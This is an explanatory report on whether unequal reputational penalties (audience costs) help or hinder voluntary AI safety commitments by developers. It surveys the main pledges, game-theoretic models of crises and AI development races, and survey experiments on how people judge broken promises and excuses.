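# Do unequal reputational penalties for broken promises sustain or undermine voluntary AI safety commitments?

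## What an audience cost is, and what AI developers have promised

An audience cost is the penalty an actor suffers from the people watching it when it makes a public commitment and then breaks it. The term comes from the study of international crises, and the political scientist James Fearon popularised it in a 1994 article. He argued that democratic leaders are penalised more for backing down than authoritarian leaders are, and can therefore make more believable threats. Since 2023, companies that develop advanced AI have made many public promises about safety that no law required at the time (voluntary safety commitments). If customers, employees and investors punish a company for breaking such a promise, the promise may bind the company even where no regulator enforces it. The promise may not bind the company if these groups don't punish broken promises, or if they punish some companies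 and excuse others.

Suppose a president threatens to attack a neighbouring country unless it withdraws its troops from a disputed island. The troops stay, the president does nothing, and the president's approval rating falls from 50% to 35%. Some voters wanted the island defended and would have been angry at inaction even without the threat. If inaction alone would have lowered the rating by 5 points, those 5 points are the policy cost, the penalty for what the president did. The other 10 points are the inconsistency cost, the penalty for breaking one's word. Only the inconsistency cost is an audience cost in the strict sense, because only that part depends on the threat.

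The distinction matters just as much for a company. Suppose an AI developer promises to let outside experts test every model before release, then releases one untested, and customers leave. If those customers would have left any developer that released an untested model, the promise made no difference. A promise binds a company only to the extent that the company loses more by breaking it than it would have lost by doing the same thing without having promised.

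### What developers have promised

The main commitments fall into a few families.

| Commitment | When | Who promised | What they promised | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023; more signatories in September 2023 and July 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI; nine others later | Eight promises, including testing for dangerous abilities, protecting models from theft and reporting publicly on their limits | US government |
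| Frontier safety policies | From September 2023 | Individual developers, among them Anthropic | To test for and limit severe risks from their most capable models, under rules each developer writes | The public |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | May 2024 | 16 companies at first | To publish a safety framework of this kind | UK and South Korean governments |
| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | February 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, several Indian firms and others | To improve data on how people use AI, and testing across languages | Indian government |
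| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026; deadlines added in December | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and board oversight | US president |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | November 2026 | Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and others | To disclose known risks, keep the ability to shut models down and share information on incidents | The governments that also signed |

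How much a company risks by signing depends heavily on the wording, and the 2023 commitments were loosely worded. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, had to break the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no items before they could score anyone, because the original text gave no test of whether a company had done enough to, for example, "empower" its trust and safety teams. The July text also covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company that trailed the leaders could sign without having any product covered. For the companies that joined in September, the White House instead set the threshold at each company's own most advanced model.

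Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed to another gap. The companies agreed to red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model do harm, but the text included nothing about how the results would affect release decisions. A company could find a danger, release the model anyway and still have kept its word.

Frontier safety policies are more specific. Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Some of these policies have contained a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. This is potentially the most expensive promise a developer can make. At the Seoul summit, companies jointly pledged to write such policies, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* listed signatories from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia. The British government's page, *Frontier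 AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025. Because each company writes its own policy, the same conduct can break one company's promise but not another's. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge but added, in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor, that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it.

The pledges of 2026 vary a good deal. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the two New Delhi commitments as safety commitments. But according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, they concern measuring AI's economic use and evaluating systems in different languages and cultures, so they have little to do with severe risks.

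The White House accord is closer to the earlier promises. It created no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump told reporters that it was morally binding, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*.) The accord had no dates at first, but in December the companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Deadlines make a breach much easier to spot. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies agreed only to "aim" to hold a board-level review by the end of January, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to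 'monitor model safety'*.

The Paris Call is softer still. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so each of them can say that it was not appropriate. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the document lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies and notes that the statement remains open to new endorsements, while the Dutch version, a day later, lists nine. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which all signed in Washington, are on neither list.

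### Who is watching, and what they need to know

AI developers made most of these promises to governments, which can pass laws if they are disappointed. Other audiences can use only their own dealings with the company as leverage. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta mentioned one of these audiences, customers, when he said the accord should give "the American people and our customers confidence" in the technology (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*, 2026).

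Customers, from individual chatbot users to government departments, can withhold subscriptions and contracts. Their leverage depends on whether a rival sells something as good. They may take their business to a competitor that never made the promise, but the company that broke it still loses the revenue.

Employees can leave, refuse to join or speak out, and they are the people most likely to know whether a promised test took place. Many of them clearly care about AI safety. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could slow development (Hsiao, 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*). This is evidence of what they want governments and the industry to do, but weaker evidence of whether they would resign over a broken promise, because resigning is a much bigger sacrifice than signing a statement.

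Investors can withhold money or demand better terms. But an investor who cares only about returns has no reason to mind a breach unless it threatens those returns, for example by driving away customers or staff. Such an investor may well be pleased by a breach that gets a product to market sooner.

None of these groups can impose an inconsistency cost unless it knows what the company promised and that the company did something else. Both are hard to learn. The promises are spread over many documents, and Wang and colleagues found that nobody had set up a mechanism to monitor the 2023 commitments. Except in the promise on public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish evidence that they were complying. If a company says nothing about how it protects its models from theft, an outsider cannot tell whether it has kept its promise to protect them.

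### Four ways in which penalties can be unequal

Audience costs are asymmetric when the same breach brings different penalties, most obviously for different firms. For example, two developers might each release a model without the testing they had promised, but only one had recruited staff and won customers by stressing its concern for safety. The public may be more shocked by that developer's breach, or more willing to believe its excuses. A company that sells to cautious corporate buyers is also more exposed to reputational damage than one that relies on advertising.

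A second comparison is between the penalty for breaking a promise and the reward for making it. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks the conduct of AI companies, advises developers to take good actions and announce them, partly because announcing them earns credit. The reward may be press coverage, recruits or political goodwill. It arrives at once, while the penalty comes later and only if somebody notices the breach.

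A company that looks only at its own interest, and would rather skip a safety measure, will keep a promise to carry it out if the penalty it expects for a breach exceeds the cost of the measure. It will make the promise if the reward for promising exceeds the smaller of those two amounts. So a large reward combined with a small penalty leads companies to make plenty of promises that they go on to break.

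Penalties also differ between audiences. Employees may be furious about a change that most customers never hear of and that investors like. These reactions are hard to add up, and the total depends on which group the company most needs to keep. A developer short of researchers has more to fear from its staff than a developer short of cash does.

Finally, the penalty may depend on how a commitment ends. In an open revision, a company announces that it is weakening a promise, as Anthropic did when it changed its RSP in 2026. In a quiet lapse, it misses or drops the promise without saying so. A possible quiet lapse followed the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, where four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, as Computer Weekly's *AI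 Seoul Summit* noted. Whether this was a breach depends on what the companies had agreed to and by when, but the public heard about it from journalists, not from the companies. If audiences punish only what they are told about, a candid company is penalized more than one that keeps quiet.

### Two rival answers

On one view, unequal penalties help to sustain promises. Over the years, a company known for safety has gained employees who joined because of that reputation, customers who pay for it and officials who listen. Breaking a promise puts all of that at risk, while a company without such a reputation has little to lose. The first company therefore has a stronger reason to keep its word, and outsiders have a reason to believe it. Other developers may then feel pressure to match it. AI Lab Watch makes a related case for public announcements, which it expects to make a company more likely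 to follow through and to encourage other companies to do the same. This view assumes that a good reputation raises the penalty, but it could also lower it if people give a trusted company the benefit of the doubt.

The opposing view is that punishing companies for breaking promises teaches them to promise little. Critics judge a developer against its own published words, so the developer with the longest and most precise policy is the easiest to catch breaking it. A rival with no policy can do the same thing and be penalized only for the conduct itself, not for breaking a promise. Competitors notice this and write vaguer policies or none.

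A heavy penalty for breaking promises discourages sincere promises as well as insincere ones if companies cannot be sure how hard their promises will be to keep. A company that is certain it will keep a promise has no reason to fear the penalty, but a developer that promises to pause until particular safeguards exist does not know how long they will take to build or what its rivals will do in the meantime. AI Lab Watch suggests conditional commitments for measures that are costly and ineffective when one company acts alone. Each developer promises to act if it gets assurance that all the others will. This makes promising less risky, but it also gives every signatory a reason to wait for the rest.

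Vague wording in recent pledges, such as "aim to" and "where appropriate", fits the second view but does not establish it. Texts that many parties must sign tend to be vague, and the 2023 commitments were vague before any company had suffered for breaking them. Better evidence would be a change in what companies promise after one of them has visibly suffered for breaking a promise. A useful test of the first view would compare companies with stronger and weaker reputations that have made equally demanding promises. Counting kept promises would not be enough, because a company can keep all its promises by making only easy ones.

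## What formal models predict when penalties are unequal

The two rival views make claims about incentives, and game theorists have built models to check whether such claims are logically consistent. A model can show what follows if customers or staff punish a broken promise by a given amount, but not how harshly they actually punish it.

### Fearon's model of a crisis

Most of this work starts from Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), which models a crisis as a war of attrition, a contest in which waiting hurts both sides and the one that holds out longer wins. Two states want the same prize, such as a piece of territory. At every moment, each can attack, back down or escalate, which here means standing firm and letting the confrontation continue. If one side backs down, the other gets the prize, and the side that backed down incurs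 an audience cost that is higher the longer the confrontation has lasted. If either side attacks, both bear the costs of war.

*Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (Özyurt, 2014) models a dispute over a prize worth v. War reduces each side's payoff by w, and backing down at time t reduces a side's payoff by c × t, where c is the rate at which the audience cost grows.

Suppose each state would lose 50 in a war. State 1 has a watchful public, so its audience cost grows by 10 a week, while State 2's grows by 5. After five weeks, State 1 would lose as much by backing down as by going to war, and from then on it will fight rather than yield. State 2 reaches the same point only after ten weeks. If the crisis lasts until week five, State 2 will retreat, because it would lose 25 by retreating and 50 by fighting. But a state that expects to retreat in week five does better to retreat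 on the first day, when its audience cost is still zero. State 1 therefore gets the prize without a fight, because its own public would have punished it more for backing down.

In this simple version each state knows the other's cost of war, but in Fearon's own model each knows only its own. States with a low cost never back down, and states with a high cost back down before the crisis reaches the point of no return. The growing penalty separates the two groups, because a state that is still standing firm after a month has accepted a risk that most bluffers would not.

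Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, and that the publicly known balance of military power has no direct effect on who yields once a crisis has begun. Leaders should therefore want their publics to be able to punish them. This is a strong form of the view that unequal penalties sustain commitments, because here the heavier penalty also leaves the actor better off.

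### How a heavier penalty can backfire

Özyurt changed one assumption and got a different answer. Some leaders in this version never back down, whatever the stakes, perhaps because they believe that politicians at home would refuse to ratify a retreat. All other leaders are flexible and may bluff. Before the crisis, each side thinks there is a probability z that its opponent is one of the stubborn ones. The side whose audience cost grows faster then has the advantage only if

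v/w > z/(1 − z).

If the prize is worth 25 and war costs 50, the left side is 0.5, and the inequality holds only when z is below one third. If each side thinks there is a 40% chance that the other is stubborn, the state with the more watchful public does worse.

State 2 acquires a reputation for stubbornness sooner because its penalty is milder. State 1 loses more by waiting, so it will wait only if there is a good chance that State 2 is about to give up. In equilibrium, flexible leaders of State 2 therefore give up at a faster rate. If State 2 is still holding out a few weeks later, State 1 has more reason to conclude that it probably faces a stubborn leader.

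Özyurt also separates the size of the penalty from how fast it grows. If State 1's penalty starts out larger and both penalties grow at the same rate, State 1 always has the advantage. The penalty can hurt State 1 only if it grows faster than the other state's.

A heavier penalty also affects which disputes begin. In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018), Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco fitted a model of repeated disputes to monthly records for 179 pairs of countries between 1993 and 2007. They counted each pair twice, once from each country's side. They estimated each country's audience cost from its conduct, whereas earlier researchers had often assumed that democracies have high audience costs. They then calculated how behaviour would change if a country's cost rose.

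In 78% of cases the country would back down less often, as Fearon's model suggests. In 81% it would also start more disputes, because a leader who cannot easily retreat is more intimidating and leaders take advantage of this. Opponents would start fewer disputes in 84% of cases. This deterrent effect was usually larger, so the long-run result was more peace in 65% of cases. These percentages are what the fitted model implies, not observed effects of real changes in audience costs, and scholars still dispute how much such costs matter in real crises.

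They also found that democracies with long-standing rivals had smaller audience costs than other democracies, and this may matter more for AI than the headline result. It suggests that voters give leaders more leeway against a rival. If customers and staff think the same way, they will penalize an AI developer only lightly for a broken promise that it blames on its competitors.

### Four ways to make a promise believable

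A penalty for going back on one's word is only one way to gain credibility. In a 1997 article, Fearon contrasted tying hands with sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands by arranging to suffer later only if they back down, for example by making a public threat. They sink costs by spending something up front that they can't recover, whatever happens next. Sending troops to a border is the usual example, although Fearon noted that pure cases are rare, and mobilising troops also ties hands.

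Tied hands persuade others by changing what the leader will want to do when the time comes to act. A sunk cost doesn't change that later choice, so it persuades only by showing that the leader cares enough to incur it.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two mechanisms to these two and classifies all four by whether an actor incurs the cost now or later and whether the cost depends on its later conduct. An actor incurs installment costs in the future whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a military base in an allied country. It incurs reducible costs now but can offset them by following through. For example, bomb shelters are expensive to build, but they reduce the damage a war would do to the country that built them.

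In 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI.

| Mechanism | When the actor pays | Does the cost depend on what the actor does later? | An example from AI, according to CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: it pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
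| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes: it offsets the cost if it follows through | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |

A voluntary safety commitment that is purely verbal falls in the first row, so its credibility depends entirely on the penalty for breaking it. Quek's survey experiments suggest that a small penalty may add no credibility. Tied hands made a threat more believable to respondents only when the penalty for backing down was high, whereas reducible costs helped even when they were low.

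Reducible costs may support a safety promise without relying on an audience. A developer that builds its testing tools early makes the promised tests cheaper to carry out, so it is more likely to keep its word even if nobody would punish a breach.

### Where the comparison with AI promises strains

Leaders make threats in a crisis to get something from an opponent, and a large audience cost can help them by getting the opponent to yield. A developer that promises to pause until its safeguards are ready has no opponent who will yield to that promise, and if it keeps its word, its rivals gain time and customers. The audience cost therefore only hurts the developer, unless the promise brings its own reward or persuades rivals to hold back too.

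In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) adapted Fearon's 1997 game to promises of restraint between states, not companies. In their model, State A expects to gain an overwhelming advantage from AI and promises not to use it to threaten State B's survival. State B must decide whether to believe the promise or attack before State A gains the advantage. Later, State A decides whether to keep its promise. State A may be restrained, in which case it gains nothing from exploiting its advantage, or aggressive, in which case it gains a great deal.

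In the basic version, the promise works only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the aggressive state's gain from doing so. State B can't learn from the promise which kind of state it is dealing with, because an aggressive state has good reason to make the same promise, wait for its advantage and then break it. This applies fairly well to companies. A cynical developer wants the announcement reward as much as a sincere one does, so outsiders learn little from the announcement and have to rely on the penalty.

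Patell and Guest doubt the penalty would be large enough. American voters may not want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the breach appears to benefit the United States. An AI company's customers may also not want to punish it if a breach gets them a better product sooner.

The problem gets worse over time, because the gain from breaking a promise may grow after the actor makes it, and the actor's intentions may change. Patell and Guest show that even a restrained state cannot reassure its rival if it is too likely to turn aggressive later. The highest probability the rival can tolerate is its loss from war divided by its loss from being exploited. If exploitation would be ten times as bad as war, the rival can accept at most a 10% chance that the state will turn aggressive. A company's intentions can also change, for example when it replaces its leaders.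 A penalty that seemed heavy when a developer was small may seem trivial once delaying a single release would cost it billions.

### A worked example

The following example and its numbers were invented for this report, not taken from a published model. It shows how the same penalty can both strengthen a promise and prevent it from being made.

A developer is deciding whether to promise a safety measure. The promise would bring an immediate reward, G, but the developer won't learn the measure's cost, C, until later. C is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100. Once the developer knows C, it can keep its promise and pay C, or break it and incur the audience cost, A. The developer cares only about its own interests, and without a promise it would skip the measure.

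The developer keeps its promise if the measure's cost, C, is no more than the audience cost, A. If A is 60, it keeps its promise 60% of the time, at an average cost of 30, which adds 18 to the expected cost of having promised. The other 40% of the time it incurs the penalty of 60, which adds 24, for a total of 42. For any A up to 100, the expected cost is A − A²/200, and the developer makes the promise only if G is at least that much.

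The table applies this to four developers that differ only in their audience costs.

| Audience cost (A) | Expected cost of promising | How often it would keep the promise | Does it promise if G is 30? | How often it would keep the promise if C runs from 30 to 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 20% | Yes | 0% |
| 35 | 29 | 35% | Yes | 5% |
| 60 | 42 | 60% | No | 30% |
| 100 | 50 | 100% | No | 70% |

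With a reward of 30, no developer makes the promise once its audience cost exceeds about 37. The developers that do promise will break their word most of the time, while those that would have been most reliable don't promise. Raising a developer's penalty from 20 to 35 makes its promise stronger, but raising it from 35 to 60 stops the developer from promising at all.

This happens because every developer receives the same reward. Suppose instead that the developer with an audience cost of 60 has a reputation for safety, and that promising is worth 45 to it because recruits and customers take its promise more seriously. That developer now promises, and keeps its word 60% of the time. So unequal penalties sustain demanding promises if the developer facing the heavier penalty also receives a larger reward, and deter such promises if it doesn't. If the reward exceeds 50, the penalty deters nobody,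 because a developer can always avoid it by paying for the measure, which costs 50 on average.

The last column shows what happens if rivals drop their own promises and competition raises the cost of the measure by 30, so that C now runs from 30 to 130. The developer with an audience cost of 60 then keeps its promise only 30% of the time, although its audience is as strict as before. If it had foreseen this, it would have wanted a reward of at least 55.5 before promising anything. Promises can therefore fail one after another, because the developers with the least to lose break theirs first and each breach raises the cost to the others of keeping theirs.

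An escape clause can help. If C is back in its original range, the developer with an audience cost of 60 could add wording that excuses it whenever the measure costs more than 60. It would carry out the measure just as often as before, since it would have broken its promise in those cases anyway. But it would no longer be penalized for them, so the expected cost of promising would fall from 42 to 18, and a reward of 30 would be more than enough to justify the promise. However, the audience must be able to check that the measure was that expensive, or the developer can claim the excuse every time.

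The exact thresholds depend on the invented numbers, but the tension holds for any distribution of possible costs. A higher penalty never makes a given promise less likely to be kept, and it never reduces what the promiser stands to lose by making it.

### Races between AI developers

The worked example takes rivals' behaviour as given. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models the rivals as well. Two developers race towards a major AI breakthrough. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost it 1, or skips them and moves 1.5 times as fast. The two share market revenue of 4 per round in proportion to their speed. The race lasts about 100 rounds, and the winner also gets a prize of 10,000, which the developers split equally if they tie. A developer that skips precautions risks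 a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained.

If that risk is 50%, the formulas of Han and colleagues give the following average payoffs per round to a developer.

| | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer takes precautions** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Developer skips them** | 76 | 38.5 |

A developer gets a higher payoff by skipping precautions, whatever its rival does. Yet if both skip them, each gets 38.5 instead of 51. With these speeds, private and joint interests conflict when the risk is between about 33% and 78%. At higher risks, developers take precautions out of self-interest, and at lower risks they are jointly better off skipping them. The conclusion about lower risks counts only the developers' payoffs, because in the model a developer that causes a disaster loses its winnings but harms nobody else. If the model included harm to the public, taking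 precautions would be better overall at lower risks too.

Han and colleagues then let the developers make a commitment before they race. The commitment takes effect only if both agree. If a developer agrees and then skips precautions, either its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A developer that declines to commit is not punished, whatever it does. The researchers simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most.

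When the risk is low, most developers make no commitment and take the risk. In the lower part of the conflict range, the most common strategy is to commit, take precautions and punish partners who cheat. At higher risks, developers take precautions even without an agreement. If punishing slows the punisher about as much as it slows the cheat, some developers commit and then cheat. When an institution punishes cheats instead, a smaller penalty also leaves more unsafe behaviour in the conflict range.

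In this model, developers can decline to commit without punishment, but declining gives them no head start. A developer that is willing to commit takes precautions only when its rival has committed too, and otherwise races at full speed. The conditional commitments that AI Lab Watch recommends work in the same way. A developer that writes its own safety policy and follows it whatever its rivals do does give them a head start.

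The model's punishment also differs from a reputational one. It slows the cheat directly, and it is the same for every cheat, so the model does not show what happens when some developers have more to lose than others. Han and colleagues suggest that punishment could target a cheat's public reputation. That would have a similar effect only if a damaged reputation slowed the company down, for instance because researchers left.

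### When users rely on the media

Han and colleagues assume that developers can tell when a partner has cheated. In two models from 2025, the public instead has to find out from the media. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) assumes that there is no government regulator and that the only penalty developers face is losing users. A developer earns 0.4 each time a user adopts its product, and in the main setting pays 0.1 extra to make the product safe. A user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one.

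Some users always adopt and some never do. Others follow a careful news outlet, which costs them a little and judges developers correctly 90% of the time. The rest follow a free outlet that is no more accurate than chance.

If every user followed the careful outlet, a safe developer would earn 0.26 per encounter on average and an unsafe one only 0.04. The other users treat safe and unsafe developers alike, so they give developers no incentive to be safe. With these payoffs, a developer benefits from paying for safety only if at least 31% of users follow the careful outlet. If safety costs 0.2 instead of 0.1, that threshold rises to about 63%.

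Even a large attentive group tends not to last. Once most products are safe, users see no point in paying for careful reporting and start to adopt everything. Developers then cut corners, harm to users makes careful reporting valuable again, and the cycle repeats. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues ran their main model from more than a million starting points. In 38.6% of the runs, developers ended up making only unsafe products and users adopted none. Users and developers did escape this outcome in a version with smaller populations, whose members sometimes try a new strategy at random. Cooperation broke down if safety or careful reporting cost too much, or if the reporting was too unreliable.

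Developers in this model make no promises. Users avoid unsafe products because those products would harm them, so the penalty is entirely a policy cost. The model also leaves out harm to wider society. A user has a personal reason to avoid a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but much less reason to avoid a useful one whose developer didn't test whether it could help someone build weapons.

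*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) gives media outlets interests of their own and adds a regulator. An outlet gains reputation when its recommendation is right and loses some when it is wrong. It can investigate, at a cost, or guess. If all users follow the media and guesses are wrong half the time, investigating is worthwhile only if it costs less than half the sum of the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong. When that holds, and developers gain more from adoption than they spend on safety, safe development is stable even though regulators do nothing. When outlets have little to gain from accuracy and little to lose from mistakes, careful reporting collapses and unsafe development spreads.

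The result depends on the assumption that users never adopt a product the media has warned them about. In the model, they can only follow the media's advice or never adopt AI at all. But in the main simulations an unsafe product still gives users a fifth of the benefit of a safe one, so they would gain more by adopting it despite a warning than by going without. If many real users did this, a developer could be exposed in the press and lose very little business.

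## Experiments on how people judge broken promises

Researchers can choose the size of the penalty for breaking a promise in a model, but they have to measure it in the real world. Studying leaders or companies that broke promises can understate the penalty because of the selection problem, since those who expect the largest penalties may keep their word. Suppose one company would lose 40% of its customers by breaking a safety promise and another would lose 5%. If both can foresee this, perhaps only the second company breaks its promise. A researcher who studies the record would then conclude that a breach drives away about 5% of customers, and would not observe the 40% penalty that deterred the first company.

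Survey experiments use invented breaches, which avoids the problem that real leaders may not break a promise when voters would hate it. Researchers write two versions of a story, one with a broken promise and one without, and randomly choose which version each person reads. The random choice should make the two groups alike in other respects, so a large difference between their answers must come from the story.

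*The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009) describes the best-known of these experiments, which Tomz ran in 2004 and published in 2007. A representative sample of 1,127 American adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Half read that the US president stayed out of the conflict, and the other half read that the president threatened to use force and then did nothing. The invader won in both versions, so only the president's conduct differed. Of those who read about the empty threat, 49% disapproved of how the president handled the situation, compared with 33% of those who read that the president stayed out. The difference is 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 10 to 22.

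Tomz also varied how far the president went before backing down. The penalty ranged from 16 points after a verbal threat to 32 points after more serious escalation.

A penalty can deter only leaders who expect it, so Tomz and three students gave nearly the same story to 47 members of the British Parliament and asked whether most British voters would disapprove. Of the members who read about an empty threat, 59% expected disapproval, compared with 15% of those who read about a prime minister who stayed out. With so few participants, the size of the 44-point gap is uncertain (the interval runs from 19 to 66), but it is very unlikely to be zero. Politicians may even expect more punishment than they would get, since slightly less than half of the American respondents disapproved of the empty threat, though this comparison is loose because the members of Parliament were judging British voters.

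### Choosing the right comparison

Tomz compared a president who made an empty threat with one who stayed out. In Fearon's model, a leader who has already made a threat must choose between backing down and fighting, so the relevant penalty is how much worse the public treats a leader who backs down than one who fights. *Optimal Domestic Constraints in International Crises* (Ashworth and Ramsay, 2019) points out that scholars often treat these two penalties as interchangeable, although they affect a leader's incentives differently.

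Voters may punish a president for going to war as well as for backing down from a threat. Trager and Vavreck (2011) objected in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz had shown that audience costs exist without comparing them with the political damage from fighting. If war would lower a president's approval by 30 points and backing down would lower it by only 16, the threat has not committed the president to fight.

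An AI developer that has promised to delay a product until it finishes certain tests faces a similar choice. Keeping the promise may annoy customers who are waiting for the product. If the developer cares about no other audience, it will keep the promise only if breaking it would annoy those customers more.

Levy, McKoy and colleagues note in *Backing Out or Backing In?* that in most of these experiments, the president who stays out publicly announces that the country will stay out. These experiments therefore compare a broken threat with a kept promise, and some of the 16 points may be credit for consistency. They include no president who says nothing. A developer that says nothing is the crucial case for AI, because researchers need it as the baseline for measuring the penalty for inconsistency.

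### Threats to act and promises to hold back

Levy and colleagues ran their own experiment in 2014 with 2,226 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The sample was younger, more male and better educated than the American public. The story was again about an invasion, but this time the president could break either a threat to send troops or a promise not to send them. The table gives the share of respondents who approved of the president's conduct.

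| What the president said first | Then sent no troops | Then sent troops |
|---|---|---|
| The United States will stay out | 51% | 41% |
| The United States will send troops if the attack continues | 29% | 53% |

Levy and colleagues compared pairs of presidents who ended up doing the same thing. When neither sent troops, the president who had threatened to send them was 22 points less popular (interval 16 to 30). When both sent troops, the president who had promised to stay out was 12 points less popular (interval 4 to 19).

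The same figures allow the comparison that Fearon's model requires, between keeping a commitment and breaking it. A president who had threatened to send troops was 24 points more popular for sending them than for not sending them, while one who had promised to stay out was 10 points more popular for staying out. The president's words therefore changed which action was better politically, which is good evidence that a public commitment can bind. But the story ended when the troops went in, so respondents had no casualties or defeats to hold against a president who kept the threat. The experiment therefore probably understates how much keeping a threat can hurt a president's popularity.

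A pause commitment is a promise not to do something, so it resembles the promise to stay out more than it resembles the threat. Respondents punished breaking the promise to stay out only about half as much as backing down from the threat. Levy and colleagues suggest two reasons. Even when the story didn't explain the change of course, respondents were 8 points more likely to assume that the president had learned something new if he had gone in than if he had backed out. The threat also specified what would trigger it, while the promise had no conditions, so respondents may have taken it to mean that the country would stay out for now. If the second explanation is right, breaking a precise safety policy probably attracts a heavier penalty than breaking a vague one.

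Levy and colleagues also asked whether other countries would believe American threats and promises in future. Breaking a threat and breaking a promise to stay out each raised the share who thought this unlikely by more than 30 percentage points. Breaking the threat also raised the share who called the president incompetent by more than 30 points, but breaking the promise raised it by only 8. People can therefore stop trusting someone's promises without thinking much less of them in other ways. An AI company could likewise keep most of its customers even if nobody believed its next safety policy.

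### How well excuses work

All of these penalties shrink when the leader has an explanation. In a 2012 experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, the president sometimes backed down after receiving new information. Levy and colleagues report that 39% of respondents approved of the president who backed down this way, compared with 33% for a president who never got involved. The difference was not statistically significant, but there was no sign of a penalty.

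Levy and colleagues tested the same excuse for both kinds of breach. They told some respondents that new information had changed the president's view of American interests, and that military experts agreed.

| Breach | Change in approval without an excuse | Change in approval with new information |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened to send troops, then did not | −22 | +14 |
| Promised to stay out, then sent troops | −12 | −2 |

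The president who dropped a threat for a good reason was more popular than one who had stayed out from the start. The president who broke a promise to stay out still lost 2 points, but that loss was too small to distinguish from zero. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested the effects of the new information and the experts' agreement separately. Each reduced the penalty, and the information helped slightly more.

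Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, found that presidents could also reduce the penalty with a weaker excuse, by saying their retreat was "in America's interest". Even Democrats who doubted Donald Trump's credibility accepted this excuse from him.

These results weaken the case that reputation alone will enforce safety promises. In a fast-moving industry, a developer can nearly always point to something new, such as a rival's release or a test that turned out not to work. The excuse worked even though respondents could not check whether it was true. But nobody in these stories disputed the president's account. A real company that cites new information may face researchers, journalists and former employees who think the reason is a pretext.

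The experiments also don't show that excusing a broken promise is a mistake. If a promised test turns out to be useless, customers have no reason to want a developer to spend months on it. But an insincere developer can give the same excuse as a sincere one.

### What people are objecting to

Approval may drop after a broken promise partly because people disliked the promise itself. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) argued that the standard experiment mixes two penalties. Some people dislike a president who says one thing and does another, and others dislike a president who threatens war in the first place. Kertzer and Brutger call the second penalty a belligerence cost.

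To separate the two, researchers need a third scenario, in which the president makes the threat and carries it out. Suppose 50% of people approve of a president who stays out, 42% approve of one who threatens and then fights, and 30% approve of one who threatens and then backs down. Researchers using the standard method would report a penalty of 20 points for backing down. But the president who carries out the threat also loses 8 points, so only 12 of the 20 are due to inconsistency.

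Kertzer and Brutger concluded from their experiment that earlier studies may have overestimated how much people care about consistency. In Levy and colleagues' figures, by contrast, the president who threatened force and then fought was about as popular as the one who stayed out (53% and 51%), so there was no visible penalty for threatening force. The samples and scenarios differed, and some respondents may have liked the use of force enough to cancel out their dislike of the threat.

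For safety promises, this part of the penalty would probably be a benefit instead. Most people don't resent a company for promising to test its products, and the promise may win it some goodwill. If that goodwill remains after the promise is broken, a developer that promised and failed could be as popular as one that never promised, even though people object to its inconsistency.

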